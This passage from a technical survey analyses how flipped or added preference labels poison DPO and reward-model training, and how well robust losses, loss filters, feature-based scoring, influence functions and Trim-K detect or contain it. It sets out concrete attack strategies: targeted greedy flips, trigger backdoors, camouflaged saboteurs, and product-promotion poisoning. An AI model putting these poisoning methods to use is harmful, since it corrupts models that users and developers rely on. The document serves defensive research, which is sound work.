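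When f = 0.6, the adversary controls most of the labels, and all three models rank the worse response higher. The cDPO model is closest to neutral. The rDPO model favors the worse response most strongly because its correction is designed for random flips, which weaken the correct preference, and so it amplifies whichever preference the labels show.

At f = 0.5, all three formulas give one half, whatever ε is. So neither cDPO nor rDPO raises the share of labels an adversary must flip to reverse a preference. The same is true when honest raters disagree. If q is the share of all labels, honest and flipped, that favour the better response, then DPO fits q, cDPO fits ε + (1 − 2ε)q, and rDPO fits (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). Each of these is below one half exactly when q is. If honest raters split 60–40, an adversary needs to flip just over 10% of the labels under any of the three losses.

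At f = 0 and f = 1, the rDPO formula gives 133% and −33%, which are not valid probabilities. The loss has no minimum in these cases, so the model keeps growing more certain until something else stops training. Honest subjects are affected as well as corrupted ones, because the correction makes the model too confident wherever the real flip rate is below ε, even if every label is correct.

Maximum likelihood is a third way to allow for random flips. Chowdhury and colleagues write its loss as −log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)] and show that the cDPO loss is an upper bound on it. The preference fitted by maximum likelihood equals rDPO's wherever rDPO's lies between 0 and 1, so it also reverses at one half.

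These formulas assume that different kinds of comparison share no features. In real models they do, so the three losses may lead to different preferences on particular pairs. A large model can also memorize individual labels instead of averaging over similar ones. DPO then makes the model certain of every label, including the flipped ones, while cDPO limits its confidence to 1 − ε. Smoothing prevents the worst overconfidence in this case, but it doesn't identify the wrong labels.

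### Choosing ε when the labels are corrupted

Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that ε is known, and suggest choosing it in practice by cross-validation, which means training with several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out comparisons. This can't work if an adversary has flipped the held-out labels in the same proportions as the training labels. The fitted preference with the lowest DPO loss on the held-out labels is q itself, which plain DPO already gives, so ε = 0 would appear best, apart from any benefit against overfitting. Choosing ε by held-out accuracy doesn't help either, because all three losses lead to the same preferred response.

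Experimenters can avoid this problem. In *TPO* (2026), for example, the researchers swap the preferred and rejected responses in 10% to 40% of the training pairs but leave the validation and test labels clean. They try ε values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 for rDPO. A developer with enough trusted labels could do something similar, but if those labels covered the subject under attack, they would also show directly that the model's preference had been reversed.

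### A test with 48,000 flips

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues compared DPO and rDPO under random and chosen flips. They flipped 48,000 (30%) of 160,000 training comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences and gave rDPO the true flip rate, ε = 0.3. The policy was a log-linear model on 384 features from a small, frozen text-embedding model.

They measured damage as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each trained policy and the one DPO learned on clean labels. For 5,000 held-out prompts, they compared the probabilities the two policies gave to 100 candidate responses. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. It measures how much the policy changed, but not whether its answers became worse.

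Two kinds of adversary chose flips. A "top-impact" adversary flipped the labels that would change the gradient most, without aiming for any particular result. A targeted adversary tried to make the model learn the reverse of the preferences in the clean labels. Its target was a set of weights as far from the reference model as clean training would move them, but in the opposite direction. A greedy search chose the flips one at a time so that their combined shift would cancel the clean gradient at that target. After 48,000 flips, only 9% of the gradient remained.

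The table also includes three other methods and a version of DPO that penalizes the model for moving away from its reference.

| Method | No flips | Random flips | Top-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DR-DPO | About 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
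| DPO with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |

With random flips, averaged over ten runs, rDPO ended up about four times closer to the clean policy than DPO did. With the same number of targeted flips, it ended up 3.7 times further away than DPO. Even the top-impact flips, which weren't chosen for a particular goal, did about twice as much damage under rDPO as under DPO.

Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the correction's assumption that flips are random and independent, which a fixed set of chosen flips violates. The distances between the models' weights are consistent with rDPO amplifying the effect of the adversary's flips. The adversary's target was 40.3 from the clean weights. The DPO model ended up 30.7 from the clean weights, and the rDPO and DR-DPO models ended up between 54 and 58 from them.

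DR-DPO gives more weight to labels that the model already considers probable. With the setting Yang and colleagues used, the weight is proportional to σ(z), the model's probability that the label is correct. This can reduce the effect of an isolated error that conflicts with everything else the model has learned. But if the adversary's labels are the consistent ones, the model may assign low probability to the honest labels instead. In this experiment, DR-DPO also did worse than DPO on random flips.

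WDPO and KLDPO look much more robust, since their scores barely change from column to column. Both are designed for a different problem, in which the people or prompts in deployment differ from those in the training data. In this log-linear setting, WDPO adds a penalty that grows with the distance from the reference model. KLDPO gives up to ten times the usual weight to the labels the model fits worst, which also discourages confidence.

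Even with no labels flipped, both methods were about 0.09 to 0.10 from the clean policy. With random flips, they were more than twice as far from it as ordinary DPO. A model that never moved from its reference would also have the same score in every column, so a steady score may partly mean that the method learns less from any labels. Still, when 30% of the labels were targeted, learning less was better than fitting the corrupted labels.

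The experiment's targeted comparison uses only one attack on one dataset, and its log-linear model is far simpler than a full language model. The attack budget is also very large, and Yang and colleagues call it a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common real attacks are. The error rate assumed in rDPO, ε, matters as much as the number of flips. The correction multiplies the effect of each flip by 2.5 at ε = 0.3, but would multiply it by only 1.11 if a developer expected 5% errors and set ε = 0.05. At that lower setting, the correction still wouldn't stop chosen flips, but it would add little to the damage.

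### How much smoothing might help

Yang and colleagues did not test cDPO. Its likely effect in their experiment has to come from the formulas and from similar methods.

The targeted adversary pushed the weights in the opposite direction to clean training. The reference model lies halfway between the clean weights and the target, about 20 from each. Smoothing mainly reduces how far a model moves from its reference. If it had done this to the attacked model without changing the direction much, the weights would have ended up between 20 and 31 from the clean ones. That would be better than DPO and much better than rDPO, but at best it would leave the model at the reference. Without an attack, smoothing would have weakened what the model learned from honest labels.

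The penalized version of DPO shows the same trade-off. Like cDPO, it keeps the model from following its labels too far, but the two aren't equivalent, because the penalty limits movement in every direction whereas smoothing limits only agreement with the labels. Yang and colleagues compared DPO with and without the penalty at smaller budgets, using 6,000 training comparisons from each of three datasets. The scores below are again distances from the clean policy, but they were measured on only two candidate responses per prompt, so they aren't comparable with the scores above.

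| Targeted flips | Stanford Human Preferences: DPO / with penalty | HH-RLHF: DPO / with penalty | UltraFeedback: DPO / with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 / 0.030 | 0.015 / 0.039 | 0.010 / 0.023 |
| 10% | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.034 / 0.048 | 0.024 / 0.027 |
| 20% | 0.076 / 0.040 | 0.083 / 0.065 | 0.049 / 0.030 |
| 30% | 0.110 / 0.043 | 0.120 / 0.072 | 0.071 / 0.032 |

At 5%, the penalty at least doubled the distance from the clean policy on all three datasets. It became clearly worthwhile only at 20%. Attacks with few flips may still be harmful. The adversary here tried to reverse everything the model had learned, and with 5% of the labels the search could cancel only about a third of the gradient at its target. An adversary who cares about one bank needs far fewer flips, and the result might barely change a measure that averages over all subjects.

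Smoothing has one advantage against such a narrow attack. If the adversary controls every label about the bank, DPO keeps pushing the model towards certainty, while cDPO stops once the model assigns probability 1 − ε to the false preference. But this limit applies to the implied margin z, which includes a factor of β, and β is often small (0.1 in the *TPO* experiments).

With ε = 0.2, the limit is odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the adversary's response. At β = 1, training can make that response up to four times as likely as before, relative to the honest one. At β = 0.1, the factor can reach 4¹⁰, or about a million. If the reference model was a billion times less likely to recommend the bank than to give the honest answer, the smoothed model could end up only about a thousand times less likely to do so.

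## Temperature and content-dependent noise models against chosen flips

cDPO and rDPO assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Real raters make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others, so researchers have built noise models in which the error rate depends on the margin, the rater or the text. These models describe careless raters better, but they don't solve the problem of chosen flips. A temperature can only stretch or shrink a preference that an adversary has reversed. A flip rate that depends on content can turn the preference back, but the labels alone don't show which preferences need it.

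### What a temperature changes

In the temperature model, a rater prefers response a to response b with probability σ(m/T), where m is the margin. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that doubling T has the same effect as halving every margin. If raters label a pair correctly 90% of the time at T = 1, they label it correctly only 75% of the time at T = 2.

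For the same reason, no one can estimate T from a single pool of raters. Tripling T and every reward leaves m/T unchanged for every pair. Careful raters judging similar responses can therefore produce the same labels as hurried raters judging very different ones. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the share of correct labels depends on both the raters' ability and the differences between the responses. If the margins follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation T, about 67.5% of labels are correct, whether T is 1 or 10.

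Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that if the developer assumes a value for T, unlimited comparisons from noisy raters reveal how much better one response is than another. The developer can infer the size of the difference from how often raters make errors, whereas perfect raters would reveal only which response is better. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise.

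*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) adds that if raters can observe everything relevant and follow the temperature model, their comparisons determine the best policy. This also holds for labels that follow an adversary's reward, as with the earlier Bradley–Terry results.

The fitted margin makes the limit clear. If a share q of the labels favour response a, a flexible model settles at

fitted margin = T · log(q / (1 − q)).

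*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) derives this formula for ordinary DPO, where T = 1. Since T is positive, the sign depends only on whether q is above one half. In the earlier bank example, honest raters chose the better answer 73% of the time, and the adversary lowered this to 27%.

| Assumed T | Fitted margin, honest labels | Fitted margin, corrupted labels |
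|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | −4 |

In DPO, raising T can make an attack worse. The loss becomes −log σ(z/T), and z already contains the factor β, so only the ratio β/T matters. A developer who doubles T because the labels seem noisy in effect halves β, which lets the model move further from its reference. With β = 0.1 and enough training, the corrupted labels multiply the probability of the bank's answer relative to the honest one by about 22,000 at T = 1 and about 485 million at T = 2. Lowering T limits the attack, but it also weakens what the model learns from honest labels in the same way.

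### Separate temperatures for raters and subjects

If a dataset identifies its raters, the developer can compare their temperatures. If one rater's log-odds are always twice another's on the same pairs, the first rater's temperature is half the second's. Only the overall scale remains unknown. Liu, Cai and colleagues consider a model of this kind, in which each rater has a commitment level θ = 1/T. A fully committed rater has θ = 1 and follows Bradley–Terry, while a rater with θ = 0 guesses at random.

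This helps when raters have the same preferences but differ in how carefully they label. At a margin of 1, a label from a rater with T = 0.5 carries about seven times as much statistical information about the margin as one from a rater with T = 2. Weighting the labels accordingly gives a more accurate reward from the same data.

If the developer keeps θ between 0 and 1, a saboteur who inverts every preference gets a θ of 0, as on Cai and Li's attentiveness scale, and has no influence. A camouflaged saboteur can gain influence by always choosing the better response on ordinary subjects, which lowers their estimated temperature. At the start of training, each label's effect on the margin is proportional to 1/T, so a saboteur with an estimated T of 0.25 has four times as much effect on the bank comparisons as an ordinary rater with T = 1.

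A separate temperature for each subject has a different weakness. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so they never compare an answer about cooking with one about banks. Disagreement about banks could mean that raters guess more on that subject or that the answers are closer in quality. The developer needs a way to set a common scale across subjects, such as a trusted rater known to be equally careful on both.

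An adversary can also make the temperature estimate misleading. Suppose honest raters almost always reject the bank's answer. If the adversary flips half of these labels, they look like coin tosses, and the subject gets a high temperature. Flipping all of them leaves the labels as consistent as before, so the subject keeps its low temperature and the data look more reliable than if only half had been flipped.

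### Tests with margin-dependent noise

Im and Li compared random flips with temperature noise in October 2025. They proved that random flips do little harm when the data form two well-separated clusters. With small adjustments, the theorem also holds for temperature noise, once the temperature is converted into an equivalent flip rate. The theorem covers training with a limited number of steps and requires a flip rate below one half by a margin that shrinks roughly as √(log N / N) for N comparisons.

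To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements about two behaviours, a desire to remove safety precautions and a willingness to make "acausal trades" (bargains between agents that cannot communicate). The model's internal representations separated the answers more clearly for the trades. Under both kinds of noise, accuracy on the trades began to decline towards 50% at a higher flip rate.

The temperature T means little without the scale of the rewards. To reach an average flip rate of 20% in this experiment, Im and Li needed a temperature of 3.7 for the safety behaviour and 20.3 for the trades. They had fitted a separate reward for each behaviour, and the rewards were on different scales.

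Im and Li also suggest using the average flip probability as ε when each label has its own. That is reasonable in their setting because the theorem requires the two clusters to point in nearly opposite directions, at least about 157 degrees apart. The model then has essentially one thing to learn, and correct labels in one cluster can make up for flips in the other. The average is much less informative when the model has to learn separate things from a dataset, as in the earlier example where ten flips out of 100 reversed what it learned about the bank. Im and Li expect a weaker guarantee against an adversary who can arrange the flips in the worst possible way, but they do not derive one.

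Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, report that their method is robust to margin-dependent flips, but they flipped a different kind of label. Each label records which of two *preferences* is stronger, for example whether A beats B by more than C beats D. They simulated these labels from the quality scores in UltraFeedback and flipped them more often when the two score gaps were similar.

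Raising the temperature from 1 to 16 did not hurt performance. Test accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.3% in one version of the method and from 67.2% to 69.5% in another, and win rates against ordinary DPO stayed between 54% and 59%. At T = 16, the strength label is wrong 47% of the time when the two gaps differ by 2 points, which makes it almost useless. The labels showing which response won were left unchanged, so the experiment suggests that the method can work without reliable strength labels but doesn't show that it can handle reversed preferences.

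Temperature noise is also an easy test for any method, because it mostly flips labels on pairs where a wrong choice does little harm. An adversary has no reason to favor those pairs.

### Flipping-Aware DPO

In *When Human Preferences Flip* (December 2025), Xu, Ye and colleagues present Flipping-Aware DPO, which treats annotation as two stages. A rater first forms a preference that follows Bradley–Terry, and the label then flips with a probability ε that depends on the responses being compared. They mention both distraction and malicious alteration as possible causes.

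Let p be the probability, according to the language model being trained, that the labelled winner is really the preferred response. The probability of seeing the label is then (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), and the training loss is

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

This is the maximum-likelihood loss for random flips, except that ε now varies. When ε is 0, the loss is the same as in DPO. When ε is 0.5, the label has no effect. Above 0.5, training pushes the model towards the rejected response. Even a moderate ε can protect what the model has already learned. If the model gives a label only a 5% chance of being correct and ε is 0.2, the label's gradient weight is 0.12, compared with 0.95 under DPO.

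A small logistic regression estimates ε from six features of each pair: the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implied rewards. Swapping the responses changes none of these features. The regression can therefore learn that labels are unreliable when the responses differ greatly in length, but not that they are unreliable only when the longer response is labeled as preferred.

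Training alternates between the regression and the language model, starting with the regression. The regression uses what the language model has learned early in training, because neural networks tend to learn broad patterns before they memorize individual mistakes. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 77% to 85% without this warm-up and 97% to 99% with it.

Xu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the method learns the same preferences from corrupted labels as DPO would learn from clean ones. The proof requires the correct flip probability for every comparison, and none of these probabilities can equal one half. A separate theorem shows that the regression converges quickly to the correct flip probabilities, but it assumes that the language model's preferences are already correct. Because each theorem assumes the other's conclusion, together they don't prove that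 training will recover the correct preferences and flip probabilities when both start out wrong.

Xu and colleagues generated a random rule based on features of the responses and flipped every label that the rule gave at least an 80% chance of being flipped. They adjusted the rule to reach the desired number of flips. This flipped every label in one region of the data and none elsewhere, which makes it a much harder test than random flips. The table shows how often a 1-billion-parameter model identified the better response in clean test pairs.

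| Method | UltraFeedback, 10% flipped | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped | HH_Golden, 10% flipped | HH_Golden, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.8% | 51.9% | 93.5% | 58.6% |
| cDPO | 62.6% | 53.9% | 93.2% | 60.9% |
| rDPO | 65.9% | 47.7% | 96.7% | 56.8% |
| Flipping-Aware DPO | 67.2% | 70.8% | 99.2% | 98.8% |

On HH_Golden, a version of HH-RLHF with an unusually clear gap between the chosen and rejected responses, DPO lost about one point of accuracy for each percentage point of labels flipped. DPO probably learned the reversed preference in the corrupted region and applied it to similar test pairs. Flipping-Aware DPO avoided nearly all of this drop in accuracy. With 40% of labels flipped, its answers beat those of the model before preference training 78.6% of the time, compared with 26.9% for DPO. At the same flip rate on UltraFeedback, it raised the accuracy of two larger models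 from 65.0% to 78.9% and from 62.1% to 78.5%.

The gains were smaller without added flips. On the original UltraFeedback labels, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 73.1%, but the win rate stayed at about 67%.

These are strong results for flips that follow a simple rule, but the test favoured the method in two ways. First, the flip model was limited to the length features in these runs to mimic an imperfect model, but the rule that chose the flips could also use length. An adversary who flips labels about a particular bank would be using a property that none of the six features measures. Second, what the correct labels taught about good answers also applied in the corrupted region. If a good answer looks much the same everywhere, the 60% of labels left intact can show that the other 40% are reversed. This wouldn't help in the bank example, because honest labels about cooking don't show whether raters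 want a chatbot to recommend that bank.

### One pattern, several explanations

If the developer adds the missing feature so that the flip model can identify comparisons about the bank, the model can represent the attack exactly, as well as a dataset with no attack.

Qu and colleagues use a more general flip model that makes the problem easy to see. It has one flip rate for labels that favour the first response and another for labels that favour the second. Modelling an attack that only helps the bank requires these separate rates. The better answer wins 27% of the comparisons about the bank, and all of these explanations fit that figure.

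| Explanation | Honest win rate of the better answer | Flip rate, labels against the bank | Flip rate, labels for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adversary flips most labels against the bank | 73% | 63% | 0% |
| Someone reverses every label | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Raters are indifferent, and an adversary helps the bank | 50% | 46% | 0% |
| Raters sincerely prefer the bank's answer | 27% | 0% | 0% |

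More labels of the same kind wouldn't rule out any row. Flipping-Aware DPO has only one flip rate per comparison, but it has the same mirror-image problem as the reliability weights of Luo and colleagues, because replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε leaves its loss unchanged. Its warm-up selects one of the two solutions, and is reliable only if most of the relevant labels were honest.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest explanation fails for a closely related problem. An observer knows exactly how a person behaves and wants to infer both what the person values and how rationally they pursue it. A person who competently pursues a goal behaves just like one who wants the opposite and systematically acts against it, and the two descriptions are about equally complex. Armstrong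 and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about values or rationality that can't come from observing behaviour.

Their proof concerns one person's fixed behaviour, not noisy labels from a crowd, but the same reasoning applies to the bank example. In a log-linear model, the explanations "answers that recommend the bank are better" and "labels about the bank are reversed" each add one parameter, the first to the reward and the second to the flip model. A rule that selects the explanation with fewer flips would pick the reward explanation, which is what the adversary wants.

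Restricting both models can help a developer tell them apart. Suppose that, apart from the bank, quality gives the honest answer a margin of 1 in some comparisons and 3 in others. Reversing every label would lower its win rates to 27% and 5%, whereas a bonus of 2 for the bank would produce 27% and 73%. A developer who allows only these two explanations can distinguish them. But the bonus pattern can come from honest raters who like the bank or from an adversary who chooses it, and the more general flip model can reproduce it too.

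Qu and colleagues show how trusted labels would resolve the ambiguity. Their method gives each label a weight, and the fitted margin is then the log-odds of the observed labels plus the logarithm of the ratio of the two sides' weights. To turn 27% back into 73%, each label against the bank needs about 7.4 times the weight of each label for it. In their proof, clean labels from the same kinds of comparison determine the weights. The proof also requires some labels on each side, because no finite weight can restore a preference if the adversary has removed every label that expressed it.

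Clean labels are expensive, so Qu and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need them. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back, then choose weights that make the model's preference agree between the two versions. This could reveal preferences that depend on accidental wording. But a model that has firmly learned to recommend the bank would do so in both versions and appear reliable. The experiments used only random flips, so they don't test this case.

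### When the unexpected preference is honest

The argument should also hold when the surprising labels are correct. Raters tend to favour fuller answers on most subjects, but they may honestly prefer a brief refusal when the request is for dangerous information, as they seem to have done in the harmlessness data that RankPoison attacked.

In a hypothetical dataset, the detailed answer wins 80% of comparisons on ordinary subjects, but only 20% on both requests for help making a poison and homework questions about chemistry. Raters sincerely prefer a refusal to the poison requests, while the chemistry labels have been reversed by an adversary who wants the chatbot to be useless to students.

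A flip model built on the assumption that detail is equally valuable everywhere would give an estimated flip rate of 100% for both subjects. Training would then push the language model towards detailed answers on both, which corrects the homework labels but also teaches the model to explain how to make poison. If the developer instead assumes no flips, the language model correctly refuses to help with poison but wrongly refuses to help with homework. Setting ε to 0.5 for both subjects discards the labels, so the language model handles each subject as it did before training. That is safe only if it already refused to help with poison.

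A person or a capable language model reading the prompts could easily tell the two subjects apart, but they would be relying on their own view of which requests deserve an answer, which comes from outside the comparisons. If that view is sound, it can serve as a source of trusted labels. If this source also prefers the right answer 80% of the time, a majority vote over nine of its labels on each subject would be correct about 98% of the time. The developer could then keep the labels about poison and reverse the ones about homework.

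## How well existing checks find or contain poisoned labels

Few developers can afford trusted labels on every subject an adversary might choose, so they rely on cheaper checks. They can test a model on held-out comparisons, discard the labels it contradicts, or search its internal activity for something unusual. Researchers have tried all three on datasets they poisoned themselves, with mostly poor results except when the person running the check already knew roughly what to look for.

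### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a language model praise or criticize a chosen name, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or Shell. They added new comparisons instead of flipping old ones. In many of these, they labeled a response that mentioned the name as better than one that raters had originally rejected. The additions came to 1% of Stanford Human Preferences and 4.6% of the HH-RLHF subset they used.

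The attack barely changed the reward models' average accuracy on clean held-out comparisons, which stayed at 71.8% on HH-RLHF and went from 72.6% to 72.7% on Stanford Human Preferences. But reward models trained on poisoned HH-RLHF data scored a response containing a name chosen for the attack above the one raters had originally preferred 88% of the time, compared with 22% for those trained on clean data. Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained language models for three rounds on the highest-scoring of 32 sampled answers. In 18 of 24 combinations of name, tone and dataset, at least 10% of the final answers used the name in the intended tone.

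Held-out accuracy misses such an attack because few of the test comparisons involve the name. With 2,300 test comparisons, the sampling error in an accuracy of 72% is about 0.9 percentage points. An attack that made the model wrong on 20 of them would lower its accuracy by about the same amount. If the test labels came from the same poisoned source, accuracy would rise as the model learned the attack.

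A test that covers the targeted subject detects poisoning much better. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) flipped the labels on 5% of about 102,000 safety comparisons, choosing the ones that taught safety most strongly. On RewardBench, a public test for reward models, the safety score of a 1-billion-parameter model fell from 92.3 to 71.8. Its chat score rose from 89.4 to 91.3, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the damage.

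### Filters that drop labels with a high loss

A common way to clean a dataset is to train a model on it, remove the labels with the highest loss, and train again. This works if wrong labels contradict the rest of the data, as isolated slips often do. But it can also remove honest labels that have a high loss and miss labels an attacker chose to flip if their loss is low.

On the question about necklaces, 70% of raters sincerely preferred the long answer. A model that fits this split gives each majority label a loss of 0.36 and each minority label a loss of 1.20. A filter that removes every label with a loss above 1 discards the whole minority, and the retrained model learns that everyone prefers the long answer. The filter can also discard honest labels on hard questions. If a model has learned to favour fluent answers, and a careful rater rejects one because of a subtle error, that rater's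 label will have a high loss.

The same filter would help the adversary who promotes a bank. In that example, 230 flips among 500 comparisons left 135 labels in favour of the better answer and 365 in favour of the bank's. A model that fits these labels gives each of the 135 honest labels for the better answer a loss of 1.31, and each of the other 365, including every flip, a loss of 0.31. The filter therefore removes all 135 labels that favour the better answer and keeps all 230 flips.

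In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested loss filters on the 42,537 comparisons in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. They added a trigger to some prompts and flipped the labels on those comparisons. They chose which comparisons to poison at random, by how closely their gradients matched the average gradient, or by how strongly a cleanly trained DPO model favoured the winning response.

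Choosing which pairs to poison by the clean model's margin required far less poisoned data than choosing them at random. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of one model's answers at 3.42 out of 5 when 0.5% of the data was poisoned this way, and at 3.43 when 4% was poisoned at random. Rando and Tramèr had found little benefit from choosing pairs with large margins when they attacked a separate reward model.

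Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data, using three methods to choose which comparisons to poison. Removing the 10% of comparisons with the highest loss missed most of the poison under all three methods. Removing low-loss comparisons instead caught 60% of the poison chosen by margin, but worked poorly against the other two kinds. Removing high-loss comparisons probably failed because the model had already learned what the trigger meant, so the poisoned labels no longer produced a high loss.

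Pathmanathan and colleagues don't report how many honest comparisons the low-loss filter removed, but we can estimate the number roughly. If the filter also removed 10% of the data, it would have discarded about 4,250 comparisons, including 1,280 of the 2,130 poisoned ones. The remaining 2,970 or so would have been honest, about 7% of all the honest comparisons. They would also have been some of the clearest, since the model fitted them best.

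The attack in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) needed no trigger. The attacker flipped labels on comparisons involving similar responses to make a reward model score one particular response above the others. On a set of about 30,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, the attack succeeded completely with 0.3% of the labels flipped, or about 90. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the many identical responses in the dataset, which allow a few flips to all support the same false conclusion.

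The loss filter removed one and a half times as many labels as the attacker had flipped, so even if it had caught every flip, it would have discarded one honest label for every two flipped ones. None of the defences tested on the language-model data, including this filter, had a significant effect. That experiment was run only once, and it measured how often the attack succeeded, not how many flips each defence caught.

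The ALIBI defence limits the influence of any one label rather than looking for bad ones. It adds random noise to the labels, then corrects for the noise statistically. On comparisons built from Amazon product ratings, with 10% of labels flipped, it reduced the success rate from 100% to about 60% for attacks that promoted a target, and to about 40% for attacks that demoted one. It made no real difference on the language-model data, where only 0.3% of labels were flipped.

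### Searching the model's internal activity

In image classifiers, poisoned examples are often separate from clean ones in the network's last layer. Pathmanathan and colleagues found no such separation in language models, even when 5% of the data was poisoned and the trigger worked. They also grouped comparisons by their last-layer gradients. A few groups consisted mostly of poisoned comparisons, but each contained only one to five comparisons, and the dataset had more than 2,000 poisoned ones.

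Shi and colleagues use a more detailed method, based on a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that translates a reward model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the features have a meaning that people can recognize, such as refusing a harmful request. Each feature i gets the score

(h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where h⁺ and h⁻ are its total activity on winning and losing responses, and C is a constant that keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the highest-scoring features for their relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 of the 16,384.

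The method uses these 32 features to give each comparison a safety score. For each response, it adds the activity of the safe features, subtracts that of the unsafe ones, and divides by the response's length. The comparison's score is the preferred response's result minus the rejected one's. Flipping the labels on the highest-scoring 0.5% of comparisons lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's RewardBench safety score from 92.3 to 83.1, whereas flipping 5% of labels at random gave 92.8.

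Shi and colleagues also used the scores to clean data. Removing the 4% of comparisons with the lowest scores raised the model's safety score to 94.2, compared with 93.0 when they removed 4% at random. Removing 10% gave a smaller gain, to 93.4, which they attribute to losing rare borderline cases that help the model generalize. They cleaned only the original dataset, without poisoning it first, so the experiment doesn't measure the catch rate or false-alarm rate for deliberate flips.

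Judging by its formula, the method would probably do well against the paper's own attack. Swapping the winner and loser reverses the sign of a comparison's score, so flips chosen from the top of the ranking would land at the bottom, where the filter removes them. This assumes that the poisoned data still lead to the right features. An adversary who promoted a bank would barely affect features about safety. The filter could also remove honest labels on a chemistry question where raters rightly preferred a detailed answer to a refusal, because the refusal would count as the safer response.

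### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much each training label helps or harms a model on some other set of comparisons. The estimate for label i is

−g_val · H⁻¹gᵢ,

where g_val is the gradient of the loss on the other set, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on label i, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the label more weight would make the model worse on that set.

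Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used influence functions to find biases they had planted in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. In one test they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses, and in the other 4.17% to favour flattery. The method ranked the flipped labels better than several outlier detectors did, and it outperformed GPT-4o.

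Each test relied on a validation set made for the fault it was meant to find. To find length bias, Min and colleagues used 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred response was helpful and short. To find flattery, they used 171 in which it was helpful and objective. When they applied the method to the original HH-RLHF labels, human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged labels to be wrong. If the annotators were right, the other 53 were false alarms. The number of wrong labels the method missed is unknown.

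The tests imitated rater bias, not an adversary, but the formula suggests how the method would handle one. In the earlier dataset of 100 comparisons, accuracy and the bank were separate features, so a trusted comparison about accuracy would give all ten flipped bank labels an influence of zero. A single trusted comparison about the bank would mark all ten as harmful.

In that example, influence functions also have an advantage over loss filters. As the model becomes certain of the flipped labels, their gradients shrink, but the second derivatives in H shrink too, and the two effects cancel. Practical approximations, including the one Min and colleagues used, add a constant that weakens this cancellation, so influence functions may still miss labels that the model has thoroughly learned.

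### Keeping poison from reaching every stage

A developer who can't find the poisoned labels may still be able to limit their effect. Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned both the reward model and an earlier stage in which the language model learned to imitate preferred answers. When they used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned language model's answers, it picked few that mentioned the target name until most of the answers to choose from mentioned it. They therefore suggest getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least using a different source for each stage.

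They estimate from the pattern across their runs that an attack on the reward model alone would probably fail unless the clean language model already mentioned the name in more than 5.3% of its samples. Pathmanathan and colleagues similarly suspect that PPO's two stages, learning a reward and then training against it, help it resist efficient attacks. DPO offers less of this protection because it has no separate reward model to reject the answers.

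Wu and colleagues recommend using more annotators and collecting fewer labels from each. They note that about 70 annotators produced some 330,000 records in PKU-SafeRLHF, so four of them could have poisoned nearly 6% of the dataset. They also recommend taking a majority vote over many labels for each question. Both measures limit the damage from one dishonest annotator without identifying anyone, but they don't help with a dataset that someone else has already collected.

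### Removing the comparisons that could do the most harm

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed Trim-K, which works on an existing dataset without identifying which labels are corrupted. The developer chooses K, which should be at least the number of flipped labels. Trim-K scores each comparison by the length of βv, which doesn't depend on which response won, and removes the K comparisons with the highest scores.

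Trim-K has an advantage over loss filters when raters disagree, because it gives all labels on the same two responses the same score. It therefore ranks the minority's labels together with the majority's, whereas a loss filter singles out the minority's.

A small example shows when removing comparisons helps. The dataset again has 90 comparisons about accuracy and ten about the bank, but the two responses now differ by 2 units in each bank comparison and by 1 unit in each accuracy comparison. With K = 10, Trim-K removes all the bank comparisons. The table shows how far the average gradient at the start of training is from its value under ordinary DPO on clean labels, with β = 1.

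| Labels | DPO | Trim-K |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0 | 0.11 |
| All ten bank labels flipped | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ten accuracy labels flipped | 0.10 | 0.12 |

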